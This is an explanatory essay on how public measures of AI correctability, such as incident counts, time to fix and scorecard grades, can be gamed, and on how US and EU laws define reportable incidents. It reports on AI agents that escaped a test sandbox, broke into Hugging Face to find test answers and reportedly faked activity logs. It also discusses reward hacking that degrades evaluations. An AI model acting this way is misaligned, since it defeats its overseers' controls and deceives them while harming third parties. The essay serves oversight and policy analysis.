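# How public measures of AI correctability can be gamed, and how to check them

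## What the public numbers measure and why publishing them changes them

Outsiders increasingly judge AI companies by published numbers about their systems' mistakes: how many incidents a company had, how fast it fixed them, what share of them it made public, and what grade an outside body gave it. People read these numbers as evidence that the company catches and corrects errors, but each number can also improve when the company has done neither.

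On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). They were cases of misalignment, which roughly means that a model did something its developer did not intend. OpenAI released a new framework for reporting such cases at the same time (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

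Suppose the next announcement lists two. Perhaps the models misbehave less. Or perhaps staff find the new reporting form a nuisance, or a manager has decided that a model wandering out of its test environment is a test result and no incident at all. The figure 2 looks the same in every case. (Nor was six ever close to a total. Ten days later Madison Mills of Axios reported that the toll ran to tens of thousands, and not only at OpenAI. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, according to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. Nobody need believe that AI models misbehaved thousands of times more often in those ten days.)

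### Correctability and its four stand-ins

Readers of these numbers want to know how correctable an AI system is, meaning how reliably people notice, admit and fix mistakes in the system, and keep them fixed, before the mistakes do lasting harm. Nobody measures this directly, so people use four substitutes.

The most familiar public number is the incident count. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have, though each law and database defines it differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from two public trackers. The AI Incident Database, an open repository whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024; until 2022 the annual figure had stayed under 100. The other tracker, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects incidents from news in many languages.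 It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The trackers also keep adding incidents to past years, so earlier totals change.

California will soon add an official count to these numbers. Its SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on these incidents every year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, limits that report to anonymised, aggregated information and exempts the developers' own reports from public records requests, so readers will not be able to check the totals.

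Time to fix is the time from a stated starting event to a stated end event, so it depends largely on which events are chosen. In an invented example, a user reports a flaw on 1 March, the developer confirms it on 10 March and ships a change on 14 March, and on 2 April outside testers try new variants of the flaw and find it gone. The time to fix can correctly be reported as 4 days from confirmation to shipment, 13 days from the user's report to shipment, or 32 days from the user's report to the successful retest.

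The disclosure rate is the share of known incidents or flaws that a developer makes public. Outsiders can usually count the disclosures but can seldom see the total, which is in the developer's own files. OpenAI made six disclosures, and it knew the total better than anyone else.

Scorecard grades come from outside bodies that mark developers against a list of criteria. Examples are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers reveal about their models. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI takes the fall as a sign that companies became less transparent. That may well be right, but the average can also change because the graders changed the questions or the list of companies, so a reader needs to know that both stayed the same before attributing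 the whole drop to secrecy.

### Who uses the numbers, and what a developer stands to gain or lose

Lawmakers have the most at stake in these numbers. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and collects evidence about how well that works, so that later laws don't have to be based on guesses. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains this reasoning and lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. The OECD likewise offers its monitor to policymakers as "an evidence base".

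Customers, investors and insurers need to check that the safeguards a developer has promised exist. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information is not enough for this. It rarely reveals, for instance, whether a developer softened or withheld its bad findings. Lacking anything better, these groups rely on the published numbers. Journalists write stories about those numbers too. Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events, also depend on them, because a question about next year's incident count is settled by the published figure, whatever produced it.

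An incident can bring a developer a lot of bad press without adding to the official count. It can also lead to new regulation. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting on their own, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules for California and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Rules like these apply to the whole industry, including companies that had nothing in the news. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Yet the state told Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that this incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

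The other measures create different incentives. A short time to fix reassures customers deciding whether to build a product on the system. A developer can quote a good grade in sales meetings, while a bad one invites comparison with rivals. Each incident a developer makes public improves its disclosure rate but worsens its incident count. If reporters judge a company by its incident count and scorecard publishers judge it by its candour, it cannot satisfy both with the same decision, and it will tend to favour whichever group can hurt it more.

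### The reporting chain

Between an event and a statistic lies a chain of steps. The event happens; somebody detects it; somebody classes it as an incident; somebody reports it; somebody counts the reports. Leaving the last step aside for a moment, the arithmetic is

published count = events × share detected × share classed as incidents × share reported

where each share is a share of whatever survived the step before. Suppose a developer's systems produce 200 events in a year that ought to count. The developer detects half of them, classes 80% of those as incidents and reports 75% of those. The published count is 200 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60. The table varies that starting case. Every figure in it is invented.

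| What changed | Events | Detected | Classed as incidents | Reported | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Better detection | 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 96 |
| Suppressed reporting | 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Fewer events | 107 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 32 |
| Better detection, less reporting | 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 60 |

Better monitoring lets the developer notice 160 events instead of 100, which improves correctability and raises the published count by 60%. If monitoring stays the same but staff stop filing reports, the count falls by almost half, from 60 to 32. It would also fall to 32 if the systems really went wrong only 107 times. A developer that notices far more events but reports a much smaller share of them can publish 60 two years in a row, and a reader would take the second year for an uneventful one.

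An outsider sees only the count, which is the product of four unknown terms. Halving any one term halves the count, but some are far easier to halve than others. A memo about what belongs in the incident log can, within days, cut the share of events reported. Cutting the number of events requires improving the AI system, which is slow and may not work.

Counting, the last step, adds a further share when an outside database does it. Stanford HAI note that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and high-visibility cases. They also point out that both this database and the OECD's monitor show a sharp rise. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because the OECD's monitor relies entirely on news and the AI Incident Database draws on it heavily. Both counts would rise if reporters simply took more interest in AI failures.

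This affects whether people will get the chance to correct AI mistakes at all. In the suppressed-reporting row, the count drops from 60 to 32 because 28 incidents that would once have come to light are now hidden, and nobody outside the company can press for their repair. Someone who checks a tracker would see the drop and conclude that correction is working. A lawmaker who relies on the count would make the same mistake and see less reason to step in. A regulator could make the opposite mistake. If it treats the rise to 96 as a sign that correction is getting worse and punishes it, the developer learns to look less hard for incidents.

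### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it to govern each other. His original claim was narrower and concerned monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (reprinted in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*). In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he says he meant the remark as a humorous, throwaway line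 and based it on only limited observation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell may have been the first to describe how using a measure to make decisions corrupts it. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, he argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Under pressure to raise it, some departments made the rate unreliable by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after they had solved the crime. The pressure also distorted criminal justice itself, because some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to a string of old burglaries. Jerome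 Skolnick, whose 1966 book on policing Campbell draws on here, believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he confessed to.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was following an earlier paper by Keith Hoskin and, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, writing about examination performance.

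The differences matter in practice. Goodhart was talking about a correlation, and nobody has to cheat for a correlation to break. If complaints from users have always risen and fallen with real faults, and a developer then makes complaining harder, the old relationship is gone even if every complaint still goes into the log. Campbell adds damage to the work itself, which for AI would mean engineers repairing whatever the measure rewards. He also speaks of more and less, where Strathern's sentence has only before and after. Campbell's version fits the evidence better. He observed that Chicago's vote counts had elaborate protections and little public trust, while its census figures had few protections and wide trust, and he put this down to the fact that jobs and money hung on the votes. He also thought that the American cost-of-living index had stayed fairly clean despite its official use.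 So publishing a number need not ruin it. What it does is create Goodhart pressure, the incentive to improve the measure by whatever route, and how much harm follows depends on the stakes and on how easy the cheap routes are. (Economists have formal models of that choice.)

Goodhart recalls that the authorities who set a target often want to show that people met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The slogans leave this out. A regulator whose reputation depends on a reporting law would also want the numbers to improve.

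### Lying, bending the rules and honest effort

Here, gaming means improving a measure without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. This covers very different kinds of conduct.

A developer that receives 60 incident reports and publishes 32 as the complete total is lying, and the obvious remedies are penalties and access to the files. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* distinguishes fabrication from gaming, much as tax lawyers distinguish evasion from avoidance. Its example of gaming is a Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets a target set in tons by making a single gigantic nail, which is real and which no rule forbids.

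Hood and Piotrowska studied British budgets and found that the main tool for gaming them was "creative categorization", in which officials put spending under whichever heading flattered them. This works because headings use ordinary words with flexible meanings, and "incident" is one of them. A team can shorten its incident list without lying by filing a model's escape from a test environment under "evaluation anomalies". Tighter definitions help, but Hood and Piotrowska warn that each new category created to limit gaming opens new chances for it.

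Honest effort aimed at the wrong thing is harder to see, because nobody is hiding anything. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews, though the interviewers may have worked hard. The same thing can happen at an AI developer whose managers judge a team by how fast it closes reports. The team blocks the exact prompt that a user complained about, confirms that it no longer works, and closes the ticket the same afternoon. An auditor would find every ticket accurate, even though rewording the prompt still triggers the underlying fault.

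## Predicting how a developer will respond to a measure

Anyone who knew that the managers rewarded fast closure could have predicted that their engineers would block one prompt and move on. Regulators and scorecard publishers can predict a developer's response to a public measure in the same way. Before releasing a number, they can list every action a developer could take to improve it, estimate what each action would cost, and mark those that would also help people find and fix mistakes. If most of the cheap actions are unmarked, the number will probably improve faster than correction does.

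Making the list is the hard part, because people tend to think of lying first and stop there.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and favours whatever scores above a cut-off on that proxy. Four mechanisms can then make the proxy diverge from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

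Regressional Goodhart can occur without misconduct. Every measure contains some noise, so anyone who picks the best scores is selecting partly for luck. Suppose an insurer chooses the developer with the shortest average time to fix, ten days below the industry mean. Some of that lead may come from having had easier faults to fix that year. If luck and real speed contribute equally to the spread between developers, and both follow bell curves, the insurer should expect a real advantage of only five days. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since no measure is exact. It is also the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, which here means discounting an outstanding score in advance.

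Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a score outside the range anyone has observed. Among developers that take between 20 and 60 days to fix a fault, the quicker ones may well be better. That is weak evidence about a developer that averages four hours, which may have stopped looking for causes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built to measure. People don't expect the error because the gauge was accurate in ordinary wind.

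In the causal variant, the regulator's own action weakens the link between the measure and the outcome. Suppose that developers who publish detailed accounts of their failures have so far corrected mistakes better than others, because careful management produces both the accounts and the corrections. If a regulator then makes the accounts compulsory, every developer will publish them, but only the companies that were already carefully managed will be so afterwards. This can happen even if the regulator read the old data correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who places windmills using an accurate map of wind speeds and still goes wrong, because enough windmills in one place will change the wind.

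Adversarial Goodhart, the kind people usually have in mind, occurs when a developer acts on aims of its own. It includes the cobra effect, named after a story (possibly a legend) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A prize for the number of faults found and fixed would tempt a developer to leave many trivial faults in its models at release and then fix them in public.

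All four look alike from outside, because in each case the score improves and correction doesn't. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, therefore treats the categories as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. The remedies also differ. An auditor looking for manipulation will find none if the top developer was merely lucky, and a statistical discount does little against a developer who is deliberately gaming the measure.

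In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, roughly on how often very large gaps occur. Incident counts look worrying because one new definition can take a count from 60 to almost nothing. The lowest counts in a table may therefore result more from a few very large gaps than from safe systems.

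### Ratchets, thresholds and neglected work

There is better evidence about what people do once a target is in place, and much of it comes from the English health service. In the early 2000s the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with bad figures risked being fired. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) looked there for three habits that Soviet factory managers were known for.

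The ratchet effect arises when officials base next year's target on this year's result. The economist Alec Nove observed that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A developer that has cut its time to fix from 30 days to 20, and could manage 10, has a reason to stop at 19 if a regulator would make 10 days next year's target.

Threshold effects arise when a single cut-off for everyone makes those who miss it try harder but lets those who beat it relax. If developers have 30 days to fix a fault, one that needs three days of work may wait until day 28 while staff hurry to fix those about to miss the deadline. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%; by the end of 2002–03, the first year in which the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, the worst reached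 nearly 70%. Inspectors also found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times, and the altered records show a spike at eight minutes instead of the uneven decline seen in accurate records. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would improve average response times but leave rural patients waiting longer.

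A regulator cannot easily avoid both effects. If it bases each developer's target on that developer's own record, to keep good developers from easing off, it creates a ratchet. Replacing those targets with one industry-wide standard removes the ratchet, but performance then clusters near the standard.

Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting important work that nobody measures. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. An AI developer judged on how quickly it answers public complaints could similarly take engineers off the faults its own staff have found, which may be more dangerous.

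Even so, the targets may have reduced long waits. At the end of March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while the figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. We can't tell how much of England's improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data and much of it came from the organisations being assessed. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. That is a lot, but still a minority, so a forecaster who assumed that every organisation would game its figures would have been wrong about most of them.

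Motives account for some of the difference. Bevan and Hood sort providers into four groups. Saints report their own failures unasked. Honest triers neither advertise their failures nor hide them. Reactive gamers share the government's aims but game when they have reason and opportunity. Rational maniacs reject those aims and falsify data to conceal what they do. Only the last two groups game, but some honest triers join them after seeing gamers rewarded and learning that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A developer's candour before a measure had consequences is therefore weak evidence that it will be candid afterwards.

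### When pressure drives out real work

A measure can lead even a developer with good intentions to do less correction. The economic theory of this goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper argues that employers seldom tie pay to results, even where they can measure results well, because most jobs contain several tasks and a bonus for one changes how a person divides attention among all of them.

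Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking. In the model, teachers on a fixed wage would do a fair amount of both kinds of teaching. But their attention is limited, so the more of it they give to the tested skills, the harder it becomes to attend to anything else. A bonus for scores therefore shifts effort away from the untested part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an unmeasurable task is essential, the best bonus for the measurable one can be zero. They apply this to building contractors, whose customers can easily check whether the work finished on time but find it much harder to check attention to detail.

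A small model in the same spirit, with invented numbers, shows how abrupt the change can be. A developer divides its effort between real correction, r, and display, g. Display raises the score and does nothing else. The developer's payoff is

b(r + hg) + vr − (r + g)²/2

where b is the strength of public pressure, r + hg is the published score, h is how much a unit of display adds to the score compared with a unit of real work, and v is the developer's own interest in safety. The last term is the cost of effort, and it depends only on the total.

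One more unit of real work brings the developer b + v, and one more unit of display brings bh. Both cost the same, so the developer does only whichever brings more, and stops when the cost of another unit has risen to match the return. If b is below v/(h − 1), b + v is greater than bh and the developer does only real work. Above that point, the developer does only display.

If v = 1 and h = 1.5, the switch comes at b = 2. At b = 1.9, the developer does 2.9 units of real work and scores 2.9. At b = 2.1, it does no real work, does 3.15 units of display, and scores about 4.7. Anyone following the score would see a large improvement. But with no public pressure, this developer would have done 1 unit of real work for its own reasons, so the measure has left correction worse off than if nobody had published anything.

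The formula also shows how a regulator could discourage display. If display raises the score no more than real work does (h of 1 or less), the developer never gains by choosing it over real work. Lowering h from 1.5 to 1.25, perhaps by retesting a sample of fixes, raises the point at which the developer switches to display from b = 2 to b = 4. Doubling v would have the same effect, but outsiders have fewer ways to make a company care more.

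All of this assumes that display and real work compete for the same effort. If different people do them and the effort for each is counted separately, the last term becomes r²/2 + g²/2. The developer then sets r = b + v and g = bh, and pressure raises both.

| Pressure (b) | Shared effort: real work | Shared effort: score | Separate costs: real work | Separate costs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
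| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

With separate costs, the score still overstates the developer's real work. At b = 2.1, only 3.1 of the 7.8 points come from real work. But there is more correction than there would be without the measure, and a regulator might reasonably accept the exaggeration in exchange.

Most companies presumably fall somewhere between. One can write the cost as r²/2 + g²/2 + crg, where c runs from 0 for separate costs to 1 for fully shared effort. Once the developer is doing some of each, extra pressure increases real work only if c is below 1/h, or about 0.67 with these numbers. So a measure that is easier to inflate needs a wider separation between the people who present the numbers and the people who do the repairs. (A common budget can bring the competition back even when the two teams never meet.)

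In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the best reward for each task can be set separately when the tasks are independent in cost, and it is stronger when effort on one task makes the other easier. Keeping a thorough incident log might make other tasks easier in this way, since the developer needs the log both to publish incidents and to fix them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Critics who cite the model as proof that measurement backfires have usually assumed, without checking, that the tasks compete for the same effort.

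### When some developers are better at gaming

The discussion so far has considered only one developer, but readers of public numbers usually want to compare several. Gaming distorts these comparisons most when some companies are better at it than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were watching and in how easily they can improve on that for show. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game and less about how they would act unobserved.

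Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple version, which comes down to

score = quality + stakes × gaming skill

Suppose a developer's score is its quality plus its gaming skill multiplied by the stakes. A developer with quality 6 and gaming skill 1 outscores a rival with quality 4 and gaming skill 3 by 6 to 4 when the stakes are 0. They tie at 7 when the stakes are 1, and the worse developer leads by 10 to 8 when the stakes are 2. If both were equally skilled at gaming, it would add the same amount to each score, and the ranking would be the same at any stakes. In a large group where quality and gaming skill vary equally and independently, the score accounts for 80% of the variation in quality at stakes of 0.5, 50% at stakes of 1 and 20% at stakes of 2.

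The stakes of a measure can rise without any action by a regulator, because more people start using it. *Muddled Information* shows that revealing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. An insurer that has relied on a scorecard for years may find it less useful once big customers start reading it too.

As a remedy, Frankel and Kartik propose committing in advance to give the score less weight than it seems to deserve. In their main example, a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to the latest data settles on a weight of 0.68, whereas the best weight to commit to is 0.59. This commitment is hard to keep because people game less when the weight is 0.59, which makes the data reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. A regulator might still keep the commitment, but competing insurers probably could not, since any insurer that ignored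 useful data would lose business to the others.

Evidence from Brazil complicates this. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for it. But the high-stakes scores were also more informative about how students later did at university. Frankel and Kartik's theory is compatible with this result because it assumes that the observer cares only about natural quality, and they note that the ability to study for a test may also be worth knowing about.

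Whether AI developers resemble those students depends on which skills they use to raise their scores. Building better logs and rehearsing incident response prepares a company for a real emergency, but hiring people who are good at exploiting definitions does not. The Brazilian result is a good reason to check which kind of preparation a measure rewards before assuming that higher stakes will ruin it.

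### Gaming an evaluation or weakening it

A developer can also weaken the evaluation itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) distinguishes two regimes of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high marks without doing what its designers wanted. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays the same and the system moves effort from the things it leaves out to the things it covers. In the Campbell regime, the system puts part of its effort into making the evaluation worse, by producing output that is harder to judge.

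Companies can behave in both ways. A developer in the first regime improves its showing on the items on a scorecard. A developer in the second sends the graders a thousand pages they have no time to read, or defines incidents so unusually that nobody can compare its incidents with other developers'. Better coverage helps in the first regime but may not in the second, because the developer can confuse the graders faster than they can add criteria.

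Wang and Huang prove two results about the Goodhart regime. The first is that if an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality and influences behaviour at all, the system will put less effort into the uncovered aspects than its designers would want. The proof compares ways of dividing a fixed budget of effort, much like the shared-effort case above. It therefore does not rule out that an evaluation that increases total effort also improves the uncovered aspects.

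The second result concerns AI agents that use several software tools. Each tool adds something to check, as does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, an agent with 5 tools has at least 15 aspects of quality and one with 50 tools has at least 1,275. Three checks per tool would cover all 15 aspects in the first case and about 12% of the 1,275 in the second. Unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards zero. Wang and Huang cite their first result to claim that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but that result establishes only that distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete.

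Their account of the Campbell regime is conjecture, and they label it as such. They suspect that a system devotes all its resources to the task until it reaches some threshold of capability, and above that threshold starts to degrade the evaluation. Around the threshold, a more capable system could leave its overseers worse off. The argument assumes that evaluations cover less as systems become more capable, which is plausible but unproved. It also lacks a general proof that the balance between what a system gains and loses by degrading an evaluation shifts steadily in one direction. They haven't shown that large AI companies, which have more staff and money for such things, behave this way. As a precaution, a regulator can still ask who could interfere with its evaluation.

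For the Goodhart regime, they offer a procedure that a regulator could borrow. The regulator would list the aspects of quality, then compare how much each one matters with how heavily the evaluation rewards it, estimating both. Suppose a regulator publishes only the average time to close a report, and a developer gives equal weight to this measure and its own judgement. If the measure gives speed three times the weight it deserves, the index for speed is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. For anything the measure ignores, such as whether a fix lasts, the index is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The regulator can therefore predict, before any developer reports a figure, that the developer will put too much work into speed and too little into everything else.

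### Questions to ask of any measure

- What is the cheapest way to improve the number, and would it help anybody notice or fix a mistake?
- Which important parts of correction earn the developer nothing?
- Do the people who produce the number take time or money from the people who do the repairs?
- Does the target depend on last year's result, or is there one cut-off for everybody?
- Has anyone seen scores this good before and checked what lay behind them?
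- Are some developers better than others at raising the score, and is that skill good for anything else?
- Who has started using the number recently, and what can they do to a developer that scores badly?
- Can the developer influence the definitions, the data or the graders?

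## Deciding what counts as an incident

The quickest way for a developer to lower its incident count is to change the definition of "incident", which requires neither engineering nor lying. In an invented example, a developer's staff log 100 events in a year. Sixty stayed inside the company's own test systems, 25 reached outside computers but did no measurable harm, 12 destroyed customers' data or cost them money, and 3 injured people. The developer can truthfully announce 100 incidents, or 40 if an incident has to reach outsiders, 15 if it has to cause harm, or 3 if it has to injure someone. It can announce 1 if it counts faults rather than events and the same fault caused all three injuries.

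Lawmakers have to pick from the same range. The American states that have legislated so far picked from near the bottom.

### The American definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four categories. (A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work.)

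| Category | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them out | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
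| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour |

The three kinds of conduct are a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and escaping the control of its developer or user.

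These thresholds leave wide gaps. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first category doesn't apply. If an agent gets out of control and destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the third category doesn't apply, and the damage is $100 million too small for the second. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination.

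The whistleblower section of SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, so that it also includes unauthorised access to model weights that damages only property. The state's count of incidents uses the law's other, narrower definition, so it leaves these cases out.

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with revenue above $500 million that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. (New York and Illinois share California's definition, which does not mean that they share its deadlines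 or penalties.)

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state's first annual report is not due until 1 January 2027, so as of December there is no official count of incidents. The report must be anonymised, so it will not name companies. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Members of the public can file reports through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office isn't required to review them, as it is with developers' reports.

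Developers may later be able to stop reporting incidents to California. The office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and developers that opt for the federal rule would then satisfy SB 53 by following it, even if it doesn't require them to tell California anything. If several developers switched in the same year, California's count could fall sharply, and a reader who missed the change would think AI had become safer.

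### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of the following:

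- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and so is an indirect one.

A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, counted from when the developer learns of the incident. It allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Unlike the Act's definition, the code treats cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025, and OpenAI has signed the full code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

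Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

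The definition of a "serious" incident is still the weak point. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion. The reports go to regulators, not the public, so outsiders cannot see which incidents each company counts as serious.

### The Hugging Face breach

An event in July 2026 was a test case for both definitions. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

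Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that a security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. But an internal team at OpenAI had already seen cases of forbidden internet access in late May.

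If California's 15-day deadline had applied, its date would have depended on what "discovering" means. OpenAI would have had until 3 August if the count began with the alert. If it began when agents were first seen on the internet, the deadline would have passed in June, weeks before any of them got into Hugging Face.

California decided that the deadline did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

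In July, Arnold and Llerena were less sure. They ruled out the first three categories, which all require kinds of harm that the breach did not cause. The fourth requires no harm, but a case must satisfy all of its elements.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models did bypass restrictions and try to pass a test with stolen answers. On another reading, they simply used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts at the time did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it. (Outside investigators reported in late August, after Snow had given the state's answer, that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.)

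The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exemption appears only in the statute's fourth category and depends on what the test was for. Press summaries have made it sound broader. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local reported that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking skills in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

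The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach showed that the models could hack on their own, but most capability improvements raise the possible stakes in some way. Because the breach caused little financial damage and no injuries, Arnold and Llerena consider it far from one that kills dozens of people.

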